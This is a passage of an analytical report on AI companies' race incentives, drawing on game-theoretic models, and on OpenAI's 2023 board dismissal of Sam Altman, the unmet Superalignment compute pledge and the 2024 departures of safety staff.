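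Cooperation gets easier when companies trust each other more, gain more from shared caution, lose less if a rival cheats, gain less from cheating, or have more to fear from everyone being careless. That fear may well rise as AGI approaches, which would help. But Askell and colleagues expected close competition between the front-runners to make cooperation harder. They also noted that very rapid progress would make the race more like a one-time game, because companies would have little time to reward careful rivals or punish careless ones. They acknowledged that being first may matter less than people assume, since later entrants can learn from the pioneer's mistakes.

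Fear of a disaster can turn a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the other does, into a stag hunt, in which each would rather hold back as long as it is sure that the other will too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, calculates when this happens. Let W be the value of winning safely, D the cost of a disaster and P the chance that building the AI causes one. If the rival has stopped, stopping too is better when P is above W/(W + D). A developer who thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good should then stop once P is above 10%. One commenter pointed out that executives might put a very high personal value on winning, because advanced AI could save them from dying of old age. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that racing is not always the best choice, partly because racing makes the other side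 more likely to race.

*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), reaches a similar result with a fuller model. In their model, a firm keeps developing regardless of its rival when the danger is low compared with the profits, but when the danger is high it stops if and only if its rival does. They quote two chief executives who seem to be in the second situation. Asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would join it, Hassabis answered "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In the model, if each firm thinks its rival may well be the kind that never stops, both race until disaster strikes.

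Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, then let the firms speed up or slow down at any time. A safety line rises steadily at speed g as research and institutions improve, while the firms' top speed is 1. Disaster can strike only when the leading model is above the line, and it ends both firms' profits. The result depends on how dangerous racing is, which the authors summarise as a single rate of disaster:

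- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Here α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, they may either race or pace themselves, which means staying level with the safety line.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and firms that care only about profit will hold back at a much lower level of danger.

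This is the closest the formal work comes to showing that companies grow more cautious. If danger rises as AGI approaches, selfish companies could slow down without a law or even an agreement. But in the middle range of danger, they can also get stuck racing even though both would prefer to pace. If the leading model is already far above the safety line, waiting for safety to catch up costs the leader so much profit, and leaves it exposed to disaster for so long, that it prefers to keep racing. Companies that hurried while AI was fairly harmless may therefore find it too late to slow down, which is a serious problem for the plan of building a lead and using it to slow down at the end.

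Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If a company can hide a new model until release, it can build a lead before its rival notices and responds, so in the middle range pacing may survive only if that delay is short. This is compatible with the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, because the two models concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how close their rivals are before making a single choice, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn whether a rival is still holding back and can punish it if it isn't.

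Other work is less encouraging about what one careful company can do. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models three companies racing from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on research effort would stretch it to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. The companies race because there is a prize for arriving early and because each counts only its own share of the danger it adds. Removing only the prize cuts the risk to 12%, while keeping the prize but making each company count all the danger it adds cuts it to 33%. If only one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way.

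Gan's figures are illustrations. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the pull of the prize to make the companies race that fast, so the prize's importance is partly an assumption. In his model, if every company had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, the risk would fall only to 54%, because the companies would also raise the share they spend on making models more capable. They do this partly because companies in the model gain nothing from serving customers. Still, the result shows how a company could increase its safety budget fivefold and race faster at the same time.

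Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that as more firms compete, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, each one races even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A firm that quits would still suffer from any catastrophe, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In her team's model, a company that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, whereas in Gan's, small steps by one company may have no effect on its rivals or even make them speed up, depending on the size of the prize.

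### Investors who expect products

A company's investors, employees or internal rules can make it less careful even if its chief executive is as worried as ever. The race models leave this out because, in them, each company is a single decision-maker.

A company that spends more than it earns must keep raising money. Suppose it loses $2 billion a month and has $24 billion in the bank, enough for a year. A three-month safety delay would use up a quarter of that time, and the company would then have to raise more money with no new product to show. Even if investors never mention safety, they can discourage caution by rewarding growth, because staff will soon notice which projects get approved. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expected firms to release models even when they privately thought serious harm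 was likely, as car and chemical companies had done with their products.

But a fund that owns shares in several AI companies gains little when one of them beats another, and it could lose on all of them after a disaster. In another survey comment, a respondent predicts that developers will want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" (a reference to the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant) because of the public and regulatory backlash. The pressure should also ease once a company makes a profit, since it can then pay for a delay itself. If AI becomes very lucrative shortly before AGI, the leading companies might be freer to wait, although a delay would also cost them more in lost sales.

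According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread thinly, appear late or are hard to trace. Investor pressure is probably real, but outsiders can't easily measure it because the conversations that would reveal it are private.

### The people who stay

A company can become less cautious without any employee changing their mind, if the staff who worry most about safety leave faster than the rest. For example, a developer might have 1,000 staff, of whom 200 are especially worried about safety. Each year 30% of the worried staff and 10% of the others leave, everyone who leaves is replaced, and one in ten replacements is worried. The worried share falls from 20% to about 15% after one year, 12% after two and 10% after three. The real effect could be stronger, because each worried employee who leaves gives the others fewer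 allies and another reason to go. A reputation for speed can add to the effect if it attracts recruits who like speed. The 2024 departures from OpenAI are the obvious test case.

In this example, the company could keep the share of worried staff at 20% if about 43% of its new recruits were worried about safety. That may be plausible if AI is starting to frighten people and the company is offering them a chance to work on the problem. Existing staff can also become more worried as they see what the models can do. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so they can win concessions by threatening to leave when a memo would not be enough.

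The number of worried employees is also a poor measure of their influence. Fifty people with the power to block a release may restrain a company more than 200 who can only advise, and a safety team with no such power may mainly help the company look careful. Worried staff may also leave because the company has already stopped listening to them, in which case their leaving may change its decisions very little.

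### "Not yet dangerous"

A company that promises to become careful when its models become dangerous has to decide when that is. Models usually improve in steps, and each one resembles the last. If the last one caused no disaster, the company can reasonably say that the new one is only slightly riskier and release it too. Suppose the first model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, and each new model is 50% riskier than the one before. After ten such steps, the newest model's chance is almost 6%. The company can get there without lying or ignoring a warning if it compares each model only with the one before it.

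Commercial pressure makes this worse, as Alexander suggested in the comparison with an oil company, because people tend to settle doubtful cases in their own favor. Vagueness also weakens cooperation between companies. Askell and colleagues pointed out that if an agreement is unclear, there may be no sharp line between keeping it and breaking it. A company that can't tell whether its rival has cheated doesn't know when to retaliate, and in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, pacing works because companies fear retaliation.

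Alexander's remedy is to settle the criteria in advance, so that the company compares every model with the same fixed limit, such as a score on a particular test or a maximum estimated risk. But a precise limit can be wrong. A model that scores just below the limit on a test of biological knowledge may be dangerous in a way the test doesn't cover, and the company will still have recorded that it passed. Outside enforcement probably matters more than exact wording. Askell and colleagues compared self-regulation programmes in two industries and found that nuclear power's had done better than the chemical industry's. They thought this might be because the nuclear programme had an agreement with a government regulator that could monitor it and impose penalties.

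## What happened at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024?

OpenAI formally had its own form of outside enforcement, a nonprofit board that controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within a week, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. Over the following year, many of the staff who worked on the dangers of AGI left the company.

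The evidence about these events varies in strength. OpenAI published some of it at the time, several former employees explained under their own names why they had left, and journalists reported much more from anonymous sources. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, later sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. In 2025 and 2026, the lawsuit forced the people at the centre of the conflict to testify under oath. Musk lost in May 2026, when an advisory jury found that he had sued too late and the judge adopted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) notes that the jury did not rule on whether his complaint was justified. The sworn accounts conflict in places, and no court has decided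 between them.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, five months after promising growing caution, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that companies' methods for aligning models depend on human supervision, and that people would not be able to supervise AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI admitted that it had no way to control such a system, which it thought could arrive within the decade and even cause human extinction.

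The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work. Before trusting the system, the team would have to find ways for AI to help people check work they couldn't check alone. It would also search the system automatically for bad behaviour, and train some models to misbehave on purpose to see whether its tests caught them. The team gave itself four years to carry out this plan.

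OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of whatever it had later. If OpenAI had secured the equivalent of 100,000 chips by then and had 500,000 two years later, the pledge would amount to 20,000 chips, or 4% of the new total. OpenAI didn't specify how much it would provide each year. It also pledged the computing power to the problem, not strictly to the team. It called the team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

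### A board that could dismiss the chief executive

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, but OpenAI's board belonged to a nonprofit, which has a mission and no owners. Musk's lawyers paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify as an expert. He told the jury that a nonprofit's board usually oversees the people who run the organisation and may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined OpenAI's board in 2018, testified that she had understood the structure as a way to resist pressure from investors. The board could play this role only if the company's leaders kept it informed.

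By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman, worked at OpenAI, while McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Helen Toner were outside directors. Toner had co-written *Decoding Intentions*, the CSET report on costly signals, which came out that October and compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Altman rebuked her for it, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). Sutskever later testified that he had found the report "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that at one point he had supported asking her to leave the board. He and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman that November.

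### Sutskever's memos

Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns about Altman to her. Lawyers questioned Sutskever about those concerns in October 2025, and the LessWrong post *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces the public pages. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of the remaining ones were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

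After Sutskever talked to the three independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On the first page he wrote that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept the discussions from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop them. He also sent a similar memo about Brockman.

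OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever at length about where his information came from. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had written, for example, that the start-up investor Y Combinator, which Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he had not checked with Lightcap. Altman denies that Y Combinator fired him. Sutskever also had not spoken to several other people whose experiences he described. He said it "didn't occur to me" because he fully believed what Murati told him. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters, but when the lawyer asked whether new facts had changed his view, he said no.

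### The dismissal and the staff revolt

On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and removed Brockman as chairman. Sutskever, who gave Altman the news, testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

Over 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, testified that he had offered to create an AI project for Altman, Brockman and anyone who left with them, as California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial* reports. If most of the staff had accepted, the board would have been left in control of a company with hardly any employees. McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had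 been an "evil coup".

That weekend, Sutskever testified, the board also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He didn't know which side had suggested it. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who had both left OpenAI to found Anthropic, joined a call about it. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all, as he remembered it. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

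The clearest disagreement about the board's purpose came in a meeting between the directors and OpenAI's executives. The executives said that without Altman the company would be destroyed, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. The mission was to make AGI benefit humanity, and a nonprofit can in principle serve such a mission by closing down a business that threatens it. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with Toner, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

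He changed sides, said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, and signed the letter calling for Altman's return. At the trial, he said he had been trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In his deposition, he denied that he had worried about losing his own shares. He called the process that led to the dismissal "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

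Altman returned as chief executive later that week. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

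### Why the directors acted

At the time, many people suspected that the board had seen something frightening in OpenAI’s research. *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) mentions a Reuters report that linked the dismissal to a secret project on AI with better reasoning, and "What did Ilya see?" became a popular question online. The sworn testimony gives that theory little support. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, and his memo was largely about how Altman managed people.

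Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Business Insider's account, which Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* summarises, adds his manipulation of board processes and complaints about his management from two senior colleagues. Toner also said she first heard about ChatGPT's release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew of it. McCauley gave a similar list and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

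The dispute affected safety mainly because directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them can't judge whether a model is safe to release. McCauley testified that she had come to doubt whether the board was really overseeing the business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". According to Republic World's *OpenAI showdown*, Sutskever said at the trial that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

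One episode did concern a safety check directly. Futurism reports Murati's sworn statement that Altman once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same episode, which involved GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released the model without a review and had misled colleagues about whether it needed one. The lawyer asked Schizer to assume this was true, and Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But when OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever, Sutskever did not know whether the model had been reviewed or whether Altman had been for or against a review.

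Altman rejected the general charge under oath, calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that he spoke of "misunderstandings" and said "I was not trying to deceive the board". He called his dismissal a betrayal.

OpenAI gave its own explanation of Altman's dismissal in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale investigated it for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Altman rejoined the board at the same time. According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* later reported that the investigation had produced no written report, so outsiders can't compare the summary with the evidence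 behind it.

### Who left in 2024, and what they said

At least seven people working on AGI safety left OpenAI between the November 2023 conflict and mid-May 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*, which cites reporting by Vox. More left in the summer and autumn. The reasons below are those they gave publicly, except for the two researchers OpenAI dismissed.

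| Date (2024) | Who left | Role at OpenAI | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | William Saunders | Superalignment researcher | Later compared OpenAI's path to the building of the *Titanic* |
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | Lost trust that OpenAI would handle AGI responsibly |
| April | Cullen O'Keefe | Policy researcher | No reason reported |
| April | Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov | Superalignment researchers | Dismissed over alleged leaks |
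| May 14 | Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | A new project of personal importance |
| May 14 | Jan Leike | Head of alignment | Disagreement over the company's priorities |
| July | Jeffrey Wu | Researcher | Later criticised the shift towards profit |
| August | John Schulman | Co-founder, Leike's successor | To focus on alignment and hands-on research |
| September 25 | Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Time for her own exploration |
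| September 25 | Bob McGrew | Chief research officer | To take a break |
| September 25 | Barret Zoph | Vice-president of research | A new phase in his career |
| October 23 | Miles Brundage | Head of AGI Readiness | Independence and freedom to publish |

Aschenbrenner disputed OpenAI's reason for firing him. He told Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that the supposed leak was a document about safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said he had annoyed the company by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI replied that raising security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

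Sutskever and Leike ran the same team and resigned on the same day, but gave very different explanations. Sutskever said he was confident that any AGI OpenAI built would be "both safe and beneficial", and he praised Altman, Brockman and Murati by name. He founded Safe Superintelligence that summer. Seventeen months after resigning, he testified in a deposition that he had left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He still owned OpenAI shares, which had risen in value since he left, and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

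Leike at first posted only "I resigned". That week, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, which staff had just nine days to test for safety, according to people who spoke to Fortune. On Friday, May 17, he explained his resignation in a series of posts (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He urged the colleagues who stayed to act with the gravity their work required. Soon afterwards he joined Anthropic.

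OpenAI then dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Schulman took over Leike's responsibilities. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep rising "to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted more emphasis on testing the models the company was building, rather than on theoretical work about future ones. OpenAI presented the reorganisation as a way to bring safety researchers into its wider research. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to that argument but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

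### What became of the computing pledge

Four days after Leike's posts, six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Fortune that OpenAI had never given the team the promised 20% of its computing power. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the team instead received a much smaller amount from the ordinary budget, which the company revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget rounds, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. The sources said that McGrew delivered the refusals and that Murati was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions.

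The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas, and that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% to 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little for a long time without breaking its promise, but the team lasted only ten months.

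The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it worsened after the November conflict, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. He never returned to work after Altman came back, though he remained formally employed at OpenAI until May. One source said the team had faced the shortage from the start. If so, OpenAI was already falling short of its promise before the board tried to remove Altman.

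Almost two years later, on April 6, 2026, *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026). It drew on Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei made while at OpenAI. According to Tech Brew's summary, the magazine reported that the team got 1% to 2% of the company's computing power and the oldest hardware. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", but that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

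### Agreements that bought silence

On the weekend after Leike's posts, Vox revealed why so few former employees had spoken out as he had. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company, which often made up most of their pay. Equity "vests" when an employee has worked long enough to keep it. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. If they broke it, the company could take back their vested equity. Kahn reported that employees were also told they would lose this equity if they refused to sign. According to Obsolete, OpenAI had done this since at least 2019.

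Suppose an employee has earned $300,000 in salary over three years, spent most of it, and also holds $1.5 million in vested equity. Refusing to sign, or signing and later speaking out, could cost that person nearly everything the job had paid. Kokotajlo still refused to sign, and The Decoder reported that he put the amount at stake at 85% or more of his family's net worth.

OpenAI did not dispute that the clauses existed, but said it had never taken equity from anyone for refusing to sign. Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said the company was already changing its paperwork and that worried former employees could contact him directly. A few days later, OpenAI wrote to former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual.

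### A safety committee and an open letter

OpenAI next responded by announcing a Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the board. Altman was a member, along with directors Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. OpenAI also disclosed in the announcement that it had begun training its next frontier model. In September, it made the committee an oversight body of the board, and Altman was no longer a member. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chairman. The committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were addressed.

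On June 4, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, calling for protection for anyone who spoke up in future. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have little duty to share it with governments and strong financial reasons not to. Employees are among the few people who could hold them to account. Laws that protect whistleblowers would often not help, because they mostly cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet subject to any regulation. The letter asked companies for four commitments:

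- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
- They would let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would allow current and former employees to discuss risks in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

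OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest" AI systems and agreed that rigorous debate was needed. It pointed out that employees already had an anonymous hotline. By then it had withdrawn its threat to vested equity, which met part of the letter's first demand, but it did not adopt all four of the letter's commitments.

### The departures of the summer and autumn

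In July OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, who led its work on catastrophic risks, to a different research job and gave his safety responsibilities to another team. Obsolete took this as a sign that the work had lost priority. By August, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left, according to Meyer.

Schulman, who had replaced Leike three months earlier, left for Anthropic that month. He wrote that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that he was not leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research. This contradicts Leike's account of the job, although Leike was describing the months before May and Schulman took over only then. Suchir Balaji, another researcher, left in August for reasons that had little to do with AGI. He had concluded that OpenAI broke copyright law in training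 its models and that chatbots did society more harm than good.

Murati, McGrew and Zoph all announced their departures on September 25, and none of them mentioned safety. Altman wrote that they had decided independently and amicably, and that it made sense to handle the changes together. According to Meyer, Murati had often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial side of the company. At the time, OpenAI was preparing to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company, and it soon raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Wu, who had left in July, told Vox in September that the original nonprofit had been "disempowered".

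Brundage had worked at OpenAI for more than six years and led the AGI Readiness team, which advised on how well the company and the world were preparing for AGI. He was among the first to sign the 2023 letter calling for Altman's return. When he resigned in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier developer, nor the rest of the world was ready for AGI. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and that whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time was a separate question.

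Brundage said he left because OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much for him, and because he expected warnings about AI to carry more weight from someone outside the industry. He thought companies in general would cut corners on safety unless regulation gave them a reason not to, but he did not single out OpenAI, and he encouraged people who cared about its mission to keep working there. Obsolete and Meyer both suspected he had other reasons. Obsolete pointed to the planned change to a for-profit company, while Meyer noted that new executives had gradually taken over parts of his job. Brundage confirmed neither explanation.

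OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. Its economists moved under a new chief economist, some projects went to a new Mission Alignment team, and the other staff joined various groups. Campbell, a team member, could not find a role that let her continue the work she cared about, so she left as well. She testified in 2026 that OpenAI would find it hard to achieve its mission without that kind of work. OpenAI's spokesperson said in 2024 that independent research would give Brundage an impact "on a wider scale". The company offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models, but he had not decided whether to accept, because he worried that this might compromise his independence.

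## How much do the departures prove?

### "Nearly half"

In August 2024, four months after he resigned from OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the company's staff who worked on long-term risks had left. He said that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 of them remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

Kokotajlo did not publish a list of who left, but the publicly known names come close to his total of 14. Goldman named eight people who left after Sutskever and Leike: John Schulman, Jeffrey Wu, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Seven others, including Kokotajlo, had left by mid-May, which makes 15. OpenAI dismissed two of the 15.

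The estimate covers people who worked on controlling future AGI, not those who worked on the safety of existing products. It also counts only how many of the original 30 were still there, not anyone OpenAI hired in the meantime. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. His figures are therefore decent evidence of how many people left, but poor evidence of how much AGI safety work OpenAI was still doing.

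OpenAI did not answer Goldman before she published. A day later, a spokesperson sent her much the same statement the company had given in June about the open letter. The spokesperson did not dispute Kokotajlo's numbers or provide others.

Some retellings inflated the estimate. By October, The Obsolete Newsletter had changed it to "more than half". Kokotajlo's estimate was only two people short of a majority, which would have been 16 of 30. But "more than half" sounds like a count, and he was giving a rounded estimate from outside the company.

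### The case that OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, drew a much stronger conclusion in May 2024, before most of these people had left. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, reasoned as follows:

1. For a researcher who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic, OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work. It had the strongest models to study and huge resources, and its staff could sound the alarm if a truly dangerous system arrived.
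2. Several such researchers left anyway.
3. They would have given up that position only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its support for safety work.

Salib rejected the explanation that OpenAI was simply closing an obsolete department whose leaders were trying to stay relevant. He argued that Sutskever and Leike were skilled enough to move to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable without leaving OpenAI. Even if OpenAI had honestly changed its mind about the danger, he thought it was "wildly irresponsible" to disband the team ten months after describing that danger as existential.

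The first step is the weak one. Leike soon joined Anthropic, which had frontier models of its own, and Schulman followed him in August. If a rival offered similar models and more support, these researchers gave up far less by leaving OpenAI than Salib assumed, and they might have moved even if Anthropic was only somewhat better. Of the people on Salib's list, only Leike and Kokotajlo had said anything close to what he concluded. Cullen O'Keefe gave no public reason, and Sutskever said he expected OpenAI to build safe AGI.

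He had better evidence available. The day before his article appeared, Kahn had reported that OpenAI routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests for computing power. Such refusals are direct evidence of the company's priorities, whereas what a resignation shows about them depends on why the person resigned.

### Other reasons to leave

The board conflict gave some people, most clearly Sutskever, a personal reason to leave. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports his testimony that he had spent months gathering evidence against Altman, and it is hard to see how they could have worked together after that. But loyalty to the old board can't explain many of the other exits, since almost the whole staff had asked for Altman's return. Kokotajlo told Goldman that his concerns predated the conflict and that the removal of safety-focused directors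 "sort of sealed the deal". He took the conflict itself as evidence about the company's priorities, so the board conflict explanation partly overlaps with Salib's.

Rivals were also making good offers. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks hiring, found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. It credited Anthropic's flexible working, the freedom it gave researchers and the popularity of Claude among programmers. None of these has much to do with catastrophic risk. Fortune (2025) reported that Schulman left Anthropic after about six months to join a start-up founded by Mira Murati. Better offers do not explain the departures of Kokotajlo, who put his shares at risk, or Miles Brundage, who left for the non-profit sector. And if a researcher preferred Anthropic because it took alignment more seriously, accepting its offer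 was also a criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety.

Reorganisation helps explain the exits after May. Once OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, its members had to find new roles or leave. Rosie Campbell faced the same choice when OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team that autumn, and she left even though the company let team members look for other jobs there, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Reorganisation can't explain why Leike and Sutskever left, because they resigned before their team closed. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI broke up a team working on a problem it had said might cause human extinction.

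A researcher can also leave over a disagreement about method without either side being careless. Altman and Greg Brockman wanted more testing of the models OpenAI was building and less theory about future ones. Goldman notes that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, all prominent AI researchers, thought AGI was decades away and its dangers overhyped. If they were right, it was sensible to move staff from AGI safety to present-day problems. OpenAI could not easily use this defence, because its own people expected AGI soon. Shortly before he left, Schulman said it might arrive within two or three years, according to The Decoder. Managers' low opinion of a project might explain one or two refusals to give it chips, but it is a weaker explanation for routine refusals after a public promise.

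Finally, every company loses staff. SignalFire found that 67% of OpenAI's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 80% at Anthropic. Losing 33% in two years is about 18% a year, or 12% to 13% in eight months. At that rate, a group of 30 would have lost about four people between January and August 2024. Kokotajlo's figures imply that 14 left. The comparison is rough, because SignalFire relied on LinkedIn profiles and covered staff of every kind, but ordinary turnover seems to account for less than a third of the exits.

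OpenAI also grew, from 770 employees at the time of the board conflict to 1,700 in October 2024, according to the Obsolete Newsletter. If it hired nobody new for AGI safety, the group shrank from about 4% of staff to about 1%. If it hired 14 replacements, the group stayed the same size, but its share still fell by more than half.

### A worked example

An observer can use Bayes' rule to judge how much to learn from a wave of departures that could have several causes. The observer starts with the odds that a claim is true, then multiplies them by how many times more likely the departures are if the claim is true than if it is false.

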